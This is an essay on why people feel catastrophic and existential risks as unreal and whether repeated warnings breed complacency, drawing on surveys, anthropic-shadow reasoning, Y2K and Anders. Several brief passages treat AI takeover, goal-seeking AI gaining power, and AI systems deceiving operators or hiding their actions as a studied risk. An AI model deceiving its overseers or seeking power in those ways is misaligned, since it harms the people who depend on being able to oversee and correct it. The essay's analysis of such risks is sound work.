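# Why the worst catastrophic risks feel unreal, and whether repeated lists of them cause complacency

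## Two claims about catastrophic risk, and the terms they need

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impact and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the candidates and asked, among other things, whether to define the loss as one of potential or of expected value. The broad definition is enough here because the question is psychological. Many people who accept the arguments about these risks seem to do very little about them, and two explanations have been proposed.

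Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct this century. One morning she reads an article that briefly describes five ways it could happen, and she finds nothing in it to dispute. Yet she does not donate, write to her representative or change her vote, and by lunchtime she is thinking about something else.

One explanation, the unreality claim, is that outcomes people can only imagine feel unreal to them, even when they accept that those outcomes are possible. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist quotes a version of this claim from the journalist Bryan Walsh, whose 2019 book *End Times* covers eight such risks. Nobody has watched diseases rise and threaten the whole species, Walsh wrote, "so we treat them as unreal". *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, in which the campaign group PauseAI explains why its message is hard to get across,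 likewise says that people may consider extinction rationally without feeling it.

The other explanation, the complacency claim, is that repeated lists of catastrophic risks lower concern or action. On this view, the article and the hundred like it that she has read before are to blame. The claim is older than the debate about AI. In *Scared stiff – or scared into action*, Sandman and Valenti (1986) told anti-nuclear activists that their "bombing run" tactics, talks describing the destruction of the audience's own city, had numbed many people. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker similarly objected that few writers on technological risk think about the cumulative effect of "the drumbeat of doom". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage to dispute it.

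Either claim could be true without the other. A threat might feel unreal the first time people hear about it and no more unreal the fiftieth time. Repetition might also make people less concerned about a familiar, well-observed danger such as road traffic.

### Judging, believing, feeling, acting

"Taking a risk seriously" can mean judging it probable, believing it, feeling it or acting on it, and a person can do one without doing the next.

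Judging a risk probable means giving or accepting an estimate, while believing it means holding that estimate as part of one's picture of the world, so that it affects how one thinks about other things, such as a pension or where the grandchildren will live. Surveys collect estimates easily, but it is often unclear what thinking lies behind them. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia how likely it was that humans would be wiped out within 100 years. About 24% put the chance at 50% or more, and the average answer was about 25%. Randle and Eckersley doubted that these were considered assessments. They read them more as a general fear and uncertainty about the future, which would make the numbers closer to a mood than to a forecast. In *Beliefs about the end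 of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the US and China, the median American estimate for this century was 5%. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, and the samples also differ, but the gap is wide enough to make one wary of treating survey answers as beliefs.

In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described believing in AI risk without feeling it. He thought the arguments were strong enough to take seriously, but "it didn't feel real". When he thought of nuclear war he pictured charred cities, and when he thought of a pandemic he pictured sores and hazmat suits. For AI he tried to imagine nano-bots, but he wasn't good at it. Many of the people he met who worked on the problem were also convinced by the arguments but still had a gut expectation that things would stay normal. In this report,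 "felt unreality" means accepting that an outcome is possible or likely while having little of the feeling, or the readiness to act, that usually goes with such a belief.

Carlsmith at first thought the missing feeling might mean the argument is wrong, because gut feelings can be more accurate than explicit reasoning. He later gave his own gut feelings about AI less weight, partly because such feelings are also unreliable about death. Almost everyone knows they will die, but a terminal diagnosis comes as a surprise. He still gives the missing feeling some weight, and thinks that anyone who claims to believe something without feeling or acting like it has a reason to stop and wonder.

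The best-documented gap is between all of this and action. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. People in a Pittsburgh sample put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three (a Chicago sample put it at one in two), and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Fiske pointed out that these answers together imply about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. When asked how they felt about nuclear war, people mentioned fear, terror and worry, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. But they seldom worried about it, and Fiske concluded that "Most people do nothing", meaning that they wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organizations. She compared the average citizen to a friend of hers who had cancer and the same odds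 of dying, and who went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave and others said she was in denial, and Fiske could not tell from her data which description fitted the public.

People can also act without much feeling. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) wrote that drivers wear seat belts more from habit and social pressure than because they think about the statistics. In his experience from four decades as a risk communication consultant, people mostly judge a risk to be serious because they are upset about it, and much less often become upset because they have judged it serious.

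Psychologists' schemes come close to this four-way division. Fiske separated beliefs, feelings and actions. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) keeps those three and adds knowledge, meaning an actual understanding of weapons and policies. Both schemes put judging and believing under one heading, which is natural for researchers who work with questionnaires. A respondent who writes "10%" shows that she will give that estimate, but to find out whether she believes it, a researcher would have to look at what else in her thinking depends on it.

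### Four more terms

A counterfactual threat is one whose worst outcome has never occurred, so people know it only by reasoning about what would happen if it did. The term describes outcomes more than technologies. For example, atomic bombs have destroyed two cities, and survivors have described the destruction at length, but a nuclear war that ends civilisation is still counterfactual.

Affect is the quick good or bad feeling that a thought or image evokes, which people use when judging risk. It is less than a full emotion such as grief or dread. Someone can have a strong affective response to the word "plutonium" without worrying about it afterwards.

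Complacency here means showing less concern about a risk, or taking less protective action, than one's own beliefs about it would justify. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which covers anyone who worries less than the speaker thinks they should. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and does nothing is not complacent by this definition, though she may be wrong about the chance. To establish complacency, researchers therefore have to measure what people believe as well as what they do.

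Mobilisation is action that people take because of a warning, such as voting, donating, protesting or changing policy. Stated concern does not count, because expressing it takes little effort. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, for example, 78% agreed on a web form that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life".

### Evidence against the unreality claim

The unreality claim would be weakened if unobserved risks aroused as much feeling as observed ones. The comparison is fair only when people judge the two kinds of risk about equally likely and equally bad, since otherwise a weaker feeling may follow from a lower estimate of likelihood or harm.

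Fiske's review contains a rough comparison that favours the claim. In telephone interviews about nuclear war, Americans gave about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content, and focused more on ruined buildings than on injured people. Hiroshima's survivors spoke almost entirely of human misery. But this difference may exist because the survivors experienced the bombing themselves. People who have escaped a house fire also talk about fires differently from people who have not, and this isn't taken to show that house fires feel unreal. A better test would compare Americans' images of nuclear war with their images of a disaster that has happened and that they also know only second-hand, such as an earthquake abroad.

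Sandman gives reasons to expect the opposite result. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but the neighbourhood disaster is the one people find intolerable. Extinction is also catastrophic, exotic and memorable, so other things being equal it ought to upset people more than car crashes do. But he adds that when a catastrophe is bigger than anything on record, people tend to round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". If so, the shortfall begins in the judgement of probability, and the unreality claim is wrong about where it begins.

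Fiction also complicates the claim that unobserved outcomes feel unreal. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, yet Agar and Vilaça (2025) treat Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, as a "charismatic" extinction threat, whose appeal interferes with rational evaluation of the risk. If they are right, people need a good picture of a threat for it to feel real, and observation is only the most common way to get one. That would fit Carlsmith's trouble with nano-bots. It would also narrow the claim from outcomes that nobody has observed to outcomes that people cannot picture.

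In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Matthew Billet and colleagues ran a pre-registered study of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom thought the world would end within their lifetime. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the university's account of the research, reports that those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who believed that divine forces control the end were less likely to support prevention. So some people do respond to a catastrophe they have never observed. But perceiving a risk and supporting action against it are not the same as feeling that it is real, and a religious believer's confidence in the last days may have a quite different basis from a forecaster's 10%.

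### Repetition and number are separate variables

The complacency claim treats two possible causes as one. The first is repetition, when the same person hears warnings again and again over months or years. This might cause complacency through habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The second is the number of risks in a single message, such as five instead of one. A longer list might cause complacency through something like psychic numbing, the loss of feeling in the face of overwhelming death or threat.

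Repeating warnings and listing more risks at once also need different evidence. To study repetition, researchers have to follow the same people across many warnings, or at least compare people who have heard many with otherwise similar people who have heard few. They can test the effect of the number of risks in one session, by having one group read about a single risk and another read about that risk and four others. A finding about repetition does not carry over to the number of risks listed, or vice versa.

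The story of the woman with the article, as told, is no evidence for the complacency claim. She read a list and did nothing, which is also what would have happened if the list had no effect on her. The claim is that lists *lower* concern or action, so supporting it requires a comparison with what she would have felt and done without them. The part of the claim about repetition is wrong if neither concern nor action falls as warnings accumulate. The part about the number of risks is wrong if people who read about five risks are as concerned, and do as much, as people who read about one.

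Much of the evidence writers cite on the subject does not test whether repeated warnings cause complacency. Pinker based his complaint on Randle and Eckersley's survey, in which 52% of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love", against 42% of everyone else. But 79% of that same group also agreed with the statement about transforming our way of life, slightly more than the 77% among the rest. Among people who put the chance of human extinction at 50% or higher, 60% agreed with looking after their own, against 44% of the rest, while the two groups hardly differed on transformation. The survey did not measure how many warnings anyone had heard. Warnings may turn people inward, or people who have already turned inward may give darker forecasts.

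A single exposure can raise concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, so other people might respond differently. The shift was smaller among those who already knew the subject. A supporter of the complacency claim might attribute this to repetition, but people who have heard an argument before also have less to learn from hearing it again.

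There is little direct evidence on either claim. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results for post-Cold War research on responses to nuclear weapons, kept 256 articles, and found no coherent research community behind them. There is even less evidence on extinction itself. The investigators on *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project funded by the US National Science Foundation until 2028, describe the project as the first systematic study of public responses and call the existing literature "scanty".

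### Indifference without bias

People may also have reasons for not acting. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, people thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but that the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. By that standard, the reader who puts the chance at 10% can put other causes first without contradicting herself. Someone who thinks the threshold is absurdly high disagrees with her values or her arithmetic, and she might be ready to defend both.

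In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, although most people would expect the opposite. The simplest version of his argument assumes that the risk is the same in every century. If the chance of extinction is 10% per century, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries; at 1%, it can expect ninety-nine. Getting safely through this century is therefore worth less when the risk is high, because later centuries are just as dangerous. The conclusion depends on the danger persisting, so someone who expects it to fall sharply after a few perilous decades can reject it. That disagreement is about what the future will be like, and feeling the danger more vividly would not resolve it.

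More ordinary reasons for inaction are probably more widespread. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesnt Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear-War*, traced general inaction to a sense that individual action does not matter, which is not obviously wrong for most people. Other people dislike the proposed remedy. Sandman, who campaigned for the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, recalled listeners who agreed that the arms race might end in extinction but feared Soviet domination more.

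Fiske noted that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation. A year later, in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she warned her colleagues against assuming that this issue ought to differ from other political issues, and against the false consensus that can form among psychologists who are active on it. The same caution applies to people who work on existential risk and wonder why others don't. Before calling the reader of the article complacent, we would have to ask what that reader thinks the risk is, what she thinks she could do about it, and what she would have to give up.

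## Threats whose worst outcome nobody can observe

Whether a threat is counterfactual depends on the specific outcome. "Nuclear war" is too vague, because it covers both the bombing of two cities in 1945 and a counterfactual outcome, a full exchange in which two nuclear powers fire most of their arsenals at each other.

Some outcomes that have never happened would also leave nobody to report them. The second condition is much stronger, and the two are easy to confuse. Human extinction would meet both, but a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors, who would know a great deal about it.

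| Outcome | Closest thing people have observed | Has it happened? | Could anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid impact that kills everyone | Craters, and asteroids in orbit | No | No |
| A full nuclear exchange | The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | Probably |
| A pandemic that kills everyone | Many smaller pandemics | No | No |
| Extinction caused by AI | Accidents and misuse on a far smaller scale | No | No |
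| One's own death | Other people's deaths | Not to oneself | Other people could |

People know much more about some of these outcomes than others. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and epidemiologists have centuries of smaller pandemics to study. Researchers who study extinction by AI have no past case of even moderate size to work from.

One's own death is unusual among these threats. People will never look back on their own deaths, but they have excellent evidence that they will die because billions of others already have. So an outcome that its victim cannot observe may still be very well understood if it has happened to others. Carlsmith noticed that people who know they will die are still surprised by a terminal diagnosis, so a lack of evidence cannot be the only reason an outcome feels unreal.

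Some existential catastrophes would be observable. Greaves notes that analysts worry about outcomes that would be about as bad as extinction without killing everyone. Many people would witness a permanent worldwide tyranny, for example. The route to a catastrophe may be visible too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI erode economic and political structures until they cross a critical threshold. People would live through most of an accumulative catastrophe, though they might not recognise where it was heading.

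### What eighty quiet years show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Simple arithmetic shows how far that record supports the conclusion that the risk is small.

Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is constant, and is either 1% or 0.1%. The probability of getting through *n* years without a war is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the annual risk. For eighty years, this gives 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.448 for the higher risk and 0.999⁸⁰ = 0.923 for the lower. Eighty years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so observing them roughly halves the odds of the higher one. Someone who thought in 1945 that the two risks were equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 33%. Someone who began at three to one in favour of the higher risk should still think it more likely, at 59%.

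An annual risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of war over a century, while an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to just under 10%. It would take about 250 years without war to cut the odds that the annual risk is 1% rather than 0.1% by a factor of ten.

The record does rule out an annual risk as high as 10%, because the chance of eighty quiet years since 1945 would then be only about 1 in 4,600. For a newer technology, the record is much weaker evidence. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.904 if the annual risk is 1% and 0.990 if it is 0.1%, so ten quiet years barely help distinguish between the two. These figures all assume a constant risk. If a technology becomes more powerful each year, it may not have been capable of causing the disaster at all during its early quiet years.

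In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they concluded that the risk from all natural causes together is almost certainly lower. Their limit does not apply to nuclear weapons, biological weapons or human-caused climate change, which our ancestors did not face.

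### The anthropic shadow

An obvious objection to using survival as evidence is that nobody would be doing the calculation if humanity had died out. Survivors see a record without extinctions whether the risk was high or low, so perhaps they can learn nothing from that record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned this selection effect into an argument about natural catastrophes:

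1. Scientists estimate the rate of rare catastrophes largely from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash.
2. A severe enough catastrophe would have killed our ancestors, or left the planet unfit for observers to evolve by now.
3. Anyone who examines the traces therefore lives on a planet that escaped such a catastrophe.
4. So the traces that observers examine come from an unusually lucky set of histories.
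5. An estimate that simply projects the observed frequency into the future will be too low, and the deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the error.

The "anthropic shadow" covers catastrophes so severe and recent that observers could not find them in their own past. For example, we could never discover that an asteroid 100 km across hit the Earth within the last million years, however likely such an impact was, because we would not exist if one had hit.

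Their toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 Earths, 100 have no eruption, and humans survive on ten of the other 100. Only ten of the 110 Earths that are still inhabited, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

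If *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the probability that a survivor's past contains one is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). As *Q* approaches zero, so does this probability, however large *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that nobody should have any confidence in using history to estimate the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues applied this to a 1983 argument by Hut and Rees that particle colliders were unlikely to trigger a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years and the Earth was still here. They objected that anyone able to make this argument would find the Earth still here, however likely such a collapse was. They preferred the method that Tegmark and Bostrom had used in *How unlikely is a doomsday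 catastrophe?* (2005). If sterilising events were common, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom derived an upper limit of one such event per billion years.

The shadow matters less where scientists have other evidence. Astronomers now rely more on telescope surveys than on craters to estimate the danger from asteroids. The Moon keeps its craters for much longer than the Earth does, but researchers cannot date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period of bombardment about four billion years ago. For dangers that people create, Ćirković and colleagues said, deep history generally provides little information anyway.

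### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors cannot find a fatal catastrophe in their past, but denies that this biases their estimates. He thinks the argument for bias leaves out the evidence that life has survived at all. Long survival suggests that potentially fatal events are rare, while the frequency of such events that survivors observe tends to fall below the true rate, as with the 200 Earths. Thomas claims that these two effects cancel out.

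To illustrate the cancellation, suppose the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%, and geologists looking back over ten periods find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50% or 10%.

- The chance of surviving ten periods is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, if eruptions are common, and 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39, if they are rare. Survival alone favours rare eruptions by about 154 to 1.
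- *Given* survival, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of about 0.39 if eruptions are common and 0.10 if they are rare. This favours common eruptions by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours rare eruptions by about 40 to 1.

Someone who tossed a coin ten times, got one head and wanted to know whether the chance of heads was 50% or 10% would also get odds of 40 to 1. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the answer, because with one eruption on record, the chance that it spared humanity is 10% under either hypothesis. Anyone who looks only at the second step will think the record understates the danger. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without asking how common the disease is.

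But the geologists could not have found themselves extinct. Thomas argues that this doesn't matter, using the example of Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, but she finds that they are alive and have had one eruption. She can clearly use both facts to estimate the rate of eruptions. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same two facts. The only relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas cannot see how that would be evidence about the rate of eruptions.

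This also applies to events that nobody could survive. If a long record contains none, Jack should conclude that they are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that heads is unlikely.

Thomas expects controversy over one premise, a rule about when to match one's confidence to known chances. He finds it compelling that people should do this in ordinary situations, where they know who and where they are. Some philosophers start instead from an imagined observer who doesn't yet know which person she is. If she matches her confidence to the chances before learning who she is, learning it can shift her confidence towards worlds with fewer people, which changes the calculation. Thomas regards this as a bizarre starting point for ordinary reasoning about risk. I think he is right, but the dispute is part of a wider, unsettled debate about how to reason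 from one's own existence.

Even people who reject his argument can use the long record of human survival as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the bias, assuming that it is real and that humans had to pass some further step, such as the origin of language, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias raises their upper limits on the yearly chance of extinction by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few lucky species to reach the step would have reached it quickly and would look back on a shorter history than ours. The bias becomes severe only if the step needs a long and nearly fixed amount of time, which they thought implausible.

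Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that the risk of natural extinction is low. Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, mainly because eighty years is a short time. The selection effect matters little here, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who remembered them. The record for AI is even shorter, and it covers systems that differ from the ones people worry about. The argument that we would see a record without catastrophe whatever the risk is a poor reason to ignore the record, but a short record gives little reassurance whether or not there is a selection effect.

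### When prevention removes the evidence

A record may also be quiet because people acted. If they take a warning seriously and prevent the disaster, what they see afterwards can look exactly like a false alarm. Writers on risk often call this the prevention paradox. (Epidemiologists use the same name for Geoffrey Rose's quite different observation that a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering little to each person in it.)

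The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so software might mistake 2000 for 1900. Predictions ranged from billing errors to the collapse of technological society. Governments and companies spent an estimated A$12 billion on repairs in Australia and up to an estimated US$500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

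We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair, so we can't tell which was true from the quiet alone. For evidence, we have to look at people who had the same problem and did not fix it.

*The Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), looked at places that had prepared little and concluded that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the New Year. Yet Italy had few problems, as did small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. The pessimists also had evidence before 2000 that they might be wrong. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice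 as many in 2000, but 1999 passed without a reported failure in any critical system. Quiggin, who had been sceptical before the date, thought most organisations should have repaired things as they broke.

When the research company IDC claimed that hype about the millennium bug had cost the world US$70 billion, the head of New Zealand's readiness commission replied that IDC was relying on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology, as Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. Quiggin considers this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes a better argument, that suppliers released software patches worldwide, so the countries that did the work protected those that didn't. Quiggin responds that if shared patches were enough, Australia could have done what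 Italy did. That is fair advice for Australia, but it wouldn't have worked if every country had waited for somebody else's patches.

There is also evidence from the repairs. Writing in Gulf Times, the software engineer Martyn Thomas argued that the work had prevented tens of thousands of failures. In one case that it did not prevent, he wrote, medical software that had worked for a decade began making errors in January 2000, and women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests. In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, a former engineer of laboratory systems recalled finding faults that would have disrupted pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland.

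This evidence counts strongly against the predictions of general collapse and in favour of fixing some critical systems. Quiggin himself agrees that systems which could not tolerate an interruption needed attention in advance. People still dispute how much of the other spending was worthwhile, and they may continue to, because neither Australia nor the United States carried out a serious evaluation. Quiggin also points out that the officials in charge had a one-sided incentive, since they risked blame if they did too little, but if they did too much they could credit their own work for the lack of trouble.

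The paradox therefore gives no special support to people who issue warnings. Someone who imagined a disaster can say "nothing happened because we acted" just as easily as someone who prevented one. Whether the public trusts either of them the next time is an empirical question. With Y2K, outsiders could at least compare Australia with Italy. Human extinction allows no such comparison, because there is no second planet where people ignored the warning. Outsiders would have to rely on the other sort of evidence, the faults that people found and fixed.

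### Is it a mistake to doubt the unprecedented?

Some people hear that extinction by AI has a 10% chance this century and simply don't believe it. They may be reasoning well.

These threats have no base rate, meaning no count of how often such events happen among comparable cases. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, grant that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but point out that a group of friends could spend an hour thinking up possible ways for humanity to die out, most of which would deserve very little worry. In 1910 some people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet. That fear had mostly gone by the time the comet returned in 1986, and Agar and Vilaça suggest that the fear of superintelligence might also fade once people understand the physics better.

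The arguments for such events also tend to have many steps, so the conclusion can be unlikely even when every step sounds convincing. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they won't manage to make those goals compatible with human welfare, that the systems will be capable enough to gain power, and that AI will therefore control the future in ways that are bad for humans. Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a 41% chance. At 50% a step, it falls to about 6%.

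This arithmetic covers only one route, and there may be others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find "rogue" superintelligence implausible. In his view, the more basic problem is the power such systems would give their users, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. Someone who rejects every step about runaway goals would still have to consider that problem. Writers also have some choice in how many steps they count. Almost any event looks improbable if they divide the path to it into enough steps and forget that the later ones become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

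The main reply to the sceptic is that an unprecedented event usually has parts that are not unprecedented. Ćirković and colleagues give a clean example. Even a complete history of the Earth would not tell us the chance that a black hole will destroy it tomorrow, but astronomers can say the chance is tiny, because they know roughly what lies in our part of the galaxy. For AI, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) proposes mapping each risk step by step from the first hazard to the final harm, so that people can look for places to intervene. Researchers can study some of those steps now, such as whether a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or hides what it is doing. (How people react to a near miss is a question for psychologists. Here it is only a source of data.)

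These observations can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but they don't cover the final step to extinction. A test may show that a system deceives its operators, but not how often such deception would kill everyone. That step still rests on argument, which is a reason to be less sure about extinction than about the smaller disasters that could lead to it.

A sceptic can't infer a low probability from the lack of precedent alone. Moving from distrust of an estimate to a lower estimate is a statistical mistake. If the objection to "10%" is that nobody could know the probability, the same objection applies to 0.1%. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people also treat the future catastrophe itself as unreal, which would be a deeper fault than bad statistics.

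## Knowing without believing: Anders, Dupuy and disavowal

A person can do the arithmetic correctly and still not believe the result. Philosophers have explained this in at least three ways. Günther Anders blamed the limits of imagination and feeling, and Jean-Pierre Dupuy blames the way people think about time. Alenka Zupančič, who works in the psychoanalytic tradition, thinks people can acknowledge a catastrophe in order to avoid dealing with it. All three argue from stories and historical cases rather than experiments, and most of those cases fit more than one explanation.

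### Anders and the limits of feeling

Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933 and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. His "Promethean gap", named after the Greek Titan who stole fire for humans, is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. Past generations could imagine far more than they could do. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders called the modern person an inverted Faust, because Faust suffered from having boundless feelings but finite powers, while we can do more than we can feel.

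His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human feeling has a limited capacity.
2. Technology has given people a power to kill that far exceeds it.
3. People normally hold back from killing because they can imagine the result and feel something about it.
4. So the larger the killing, the less holds them back. For the same reason, people who live under the threat of such killing cannot fear it as much as its size warrants.

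Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, supposed that we can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people causes us no difficulty. He did not test this, but psychologists have since run experiments on how feeling changes with the number of deaths.

*Apokalypse für Anfänger* (Pollmann, 2018) notes that Anders called the resulting condition "apocalyptic blindness" in his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Besides the gap, he attributed it to faith in progress and the division of labour. People who are sure that the world must keep improving have ruled out its end in advance. People also treat the bomb as the business of politicians and generals, Anders wrote, and someone who is not allowed to meddle in a problem soon concludes that he need not worry about it. He also thought that calling the bomb a "weapon" belittles it, because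 the word makes it one thing among others. This resembles the complaint about lists of risks, although Anders was objecting to how the bomb was classified, not to its inclusion in a list.

He found an example in Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who flew a support plane on the Hiroshima mission. According to Robert Bellafiore in Compact, the flight differed little from Eatherly's earlier ones, and at the time he saw it as just another job. He later felt anguish about his part in it, tried several times to kill himself and ended up in an institution. Anders wrote to him for years, asking in one letter, "How should one repent 200,000?" The book *Burning Conscience* collects their correspondence.

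Eatherly's lack of feeling on the day fits the argument, but an airman at war might feel little for other reasons, such as distance, routine or a belief that the bombing would end the war. His later anguish is harder to reconcile with the argument, because if 200,000 deaths are too many to feel, he must have been responding to something smaller, perhaps his own act.

Anders also moves rather quickly from guilt to fear. Perhaps nobody can repent 100,000 deaths, but a woman thinking about nuclear war doesn't have to picture that many to be frightened. Picturing her own death and her children's is enough, and Anders himself thinks people can do that. The limit on feeling could explain why extinction doesn't seem thousands of times worse to her than her own death, but not why it would seem less real.

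Anders had a partial answer. In the past, he wrote, people died within a larger human world that would carry on without them. Extinction would leave nobody to remember anything, so it would be as if nothing had ever existed, and that is hard to imagine. But the woman does not need to imagine it, because fear for her children would already give her a reason to act.

### The courage to be afraid

Anders's remedy was practice, and *Commandments in the Atomic Age* tells readers to make "Atom" their first thought every morning and to stretch their imagination and feelings until they can take in what humanity can now do. He thought we live in an age that is unable to fear, and that the common remark that ours is an age of fear only helps to keep people idle. His 1962 *Theses for the Atomic Age*, which The Brooklyn Rail quotes, goes further and tells readers to frighten their neighbours as themselves.

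Anders admitted that the practice might not work, because our emotional capacity might be fixed. He thought only repeated attempts, which he called "spiritual exercises", could settle the question. He wrote that people who try to feel the danger usually find that they can't, and go back to ordinary life ashamed, irritated or even relieved. If relief is the common result, an exercise meant to produce fear could leave people calmer than before.

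The remedy also consists of daily repetition, which supporters of the complacency claim blame for the problem. Anders thought the repetition was unavoidable because even if governments scrapped every bomb, they would still know how to build more, so people would have to hold off the danger every day, for ever. That is a good reason to keep up the effort, but it doesn't show that the word "Atom" would still frighten anyone after a thousand mornings.

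Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days in Marburg, proposed a more specific use for fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he described a "heuristics of fear", which means using fear to find out what people ought to protect. People often don't notice that they value something until they see it threatened. But the worst effects of modern technology lie in the future, so nobody has seen the threat yet. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine those effects, and a second duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagine. When forecasts conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, he would give more weight to the gloomier forecast.

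Jonas also defended people whose gloomy forecasts do not come true. In a passage quoted in Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he says it would be unjust to mock them afterwards, because "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The "may" is important because, as the dispute over Y2K showed, people can disagree about whether a warning averted a disaster or was simply mistaken.

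### Does deliberate fear damage judgement?

Fuchs points out in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* that exaggeration was one of Anders's declared methods. People who set out to frighten themselves may also start to misjudge the risk. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that, unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty". Dupuy (2023), in *The War That Must Not Occur*, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's recollection that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. The arsenals grew, but there was no nuclear war that decade, so Snow was wrong to call it certain, even if the risk was serious.

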